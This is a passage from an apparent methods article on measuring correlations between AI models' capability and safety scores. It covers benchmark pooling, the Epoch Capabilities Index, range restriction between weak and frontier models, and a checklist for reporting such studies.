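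According to the paper, researchers must use the correlation for the score that ranks the models. Pooling all the questions gives the largest benchmark the most weight, whereas much of the noise in an average of benchmark scores comes from the smallest benchmarks. On one leaderboard, the same pairs of models had a high correlation with pooled questions and a much lower one with averaged benchmark scores.

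### Reporting spread and slope on a common scale

Readers can apply the formulas to their own target population if a study reports the standard deviation of its scores and the slope in original units. This works best when studies use the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides one for general capability, using the method of Ho and colleagues, which models each benchmark score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

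Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose models A and B were tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one. B's two scores indicate how much harder the hard benchmark is, so A and C can be compared even though they have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1.

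According to Epoch AI, the current index covers 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Researchers could use the index to calculate *u* for the models they study, or to report how many points a safety score changes per unit of capability. But the indexed models are also a selected group, because Epoch AI leaves out models released before 2023 and those with fewer than four benchmark scores. It also takes each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, so models tested in more settings have more chances of a lucky result.

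The index uses one number to describe a model's capability, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than that number predicted on SWE-bench Verified and often worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Researchers studying a risk that depends on coding skill might therefore do better to calculate *u* from coding tests.

### Weak models and frontier risks

A broad sample contains many models that are too weak to be dangerous, and we may learn little about frontier risk from them. For example, a model that can't plan a cyberattack never gets far enough to refuse halfway through one. New behaviour may also appear only in capable models.

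Dementaviciute and colleagues provide some evidence for this objection. In one of their tests, models had to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. More capable models scored lower, with a correlation of −0.57 between capability and success, because they more often declined, either openly or by correcting the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected it in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A study of weak models, which declined less often, would have been a poor guide to how capable models behave on this test or how persuasive they are when they comply.

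This is a good reason not to rely on the broad sample alone, but researchers can't establish much from a handful of similar frontier models either. They should report the slope, the spread and the number of model families for both ranges. If the slopes match and the frontier correlation is about the value predicted from *u*, restriction of range is enough to explain a weak correlation among frontier models. If the slopes clearly differ, extrapolating from weak models is unsafe. With five frontier models, the data will often fit both possibilities, and researchers should say so. In that case, testing several versions of a frontier model with different safety training would be more informative than testing another hundred small models.

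### A checklist for studies that report correlations

1. Name the target population and the decision that the correlation is meant to inform.
2. Explain how the models, prompts or raters entered the sample, and whether either of the correlated scores influenced the choice.
3. Give the number of models and the number of families, and resample by family if there are enough of them.
4. Report the standard deviation of each score, the estimate of *u* and where it came from.
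5. Put the slope in original units next to the correlation.
6. Report results for the full range and for the frontier separately.
7. Correct for restriction of range only if the selection rule is known and the relationship looks straight. Show the uncorrected figure, the interval, and the results for the highest and lowest plausible *u*.
8. If developers may have withheld models because of their scores, say that these models are missing, and ask the developers to test them.
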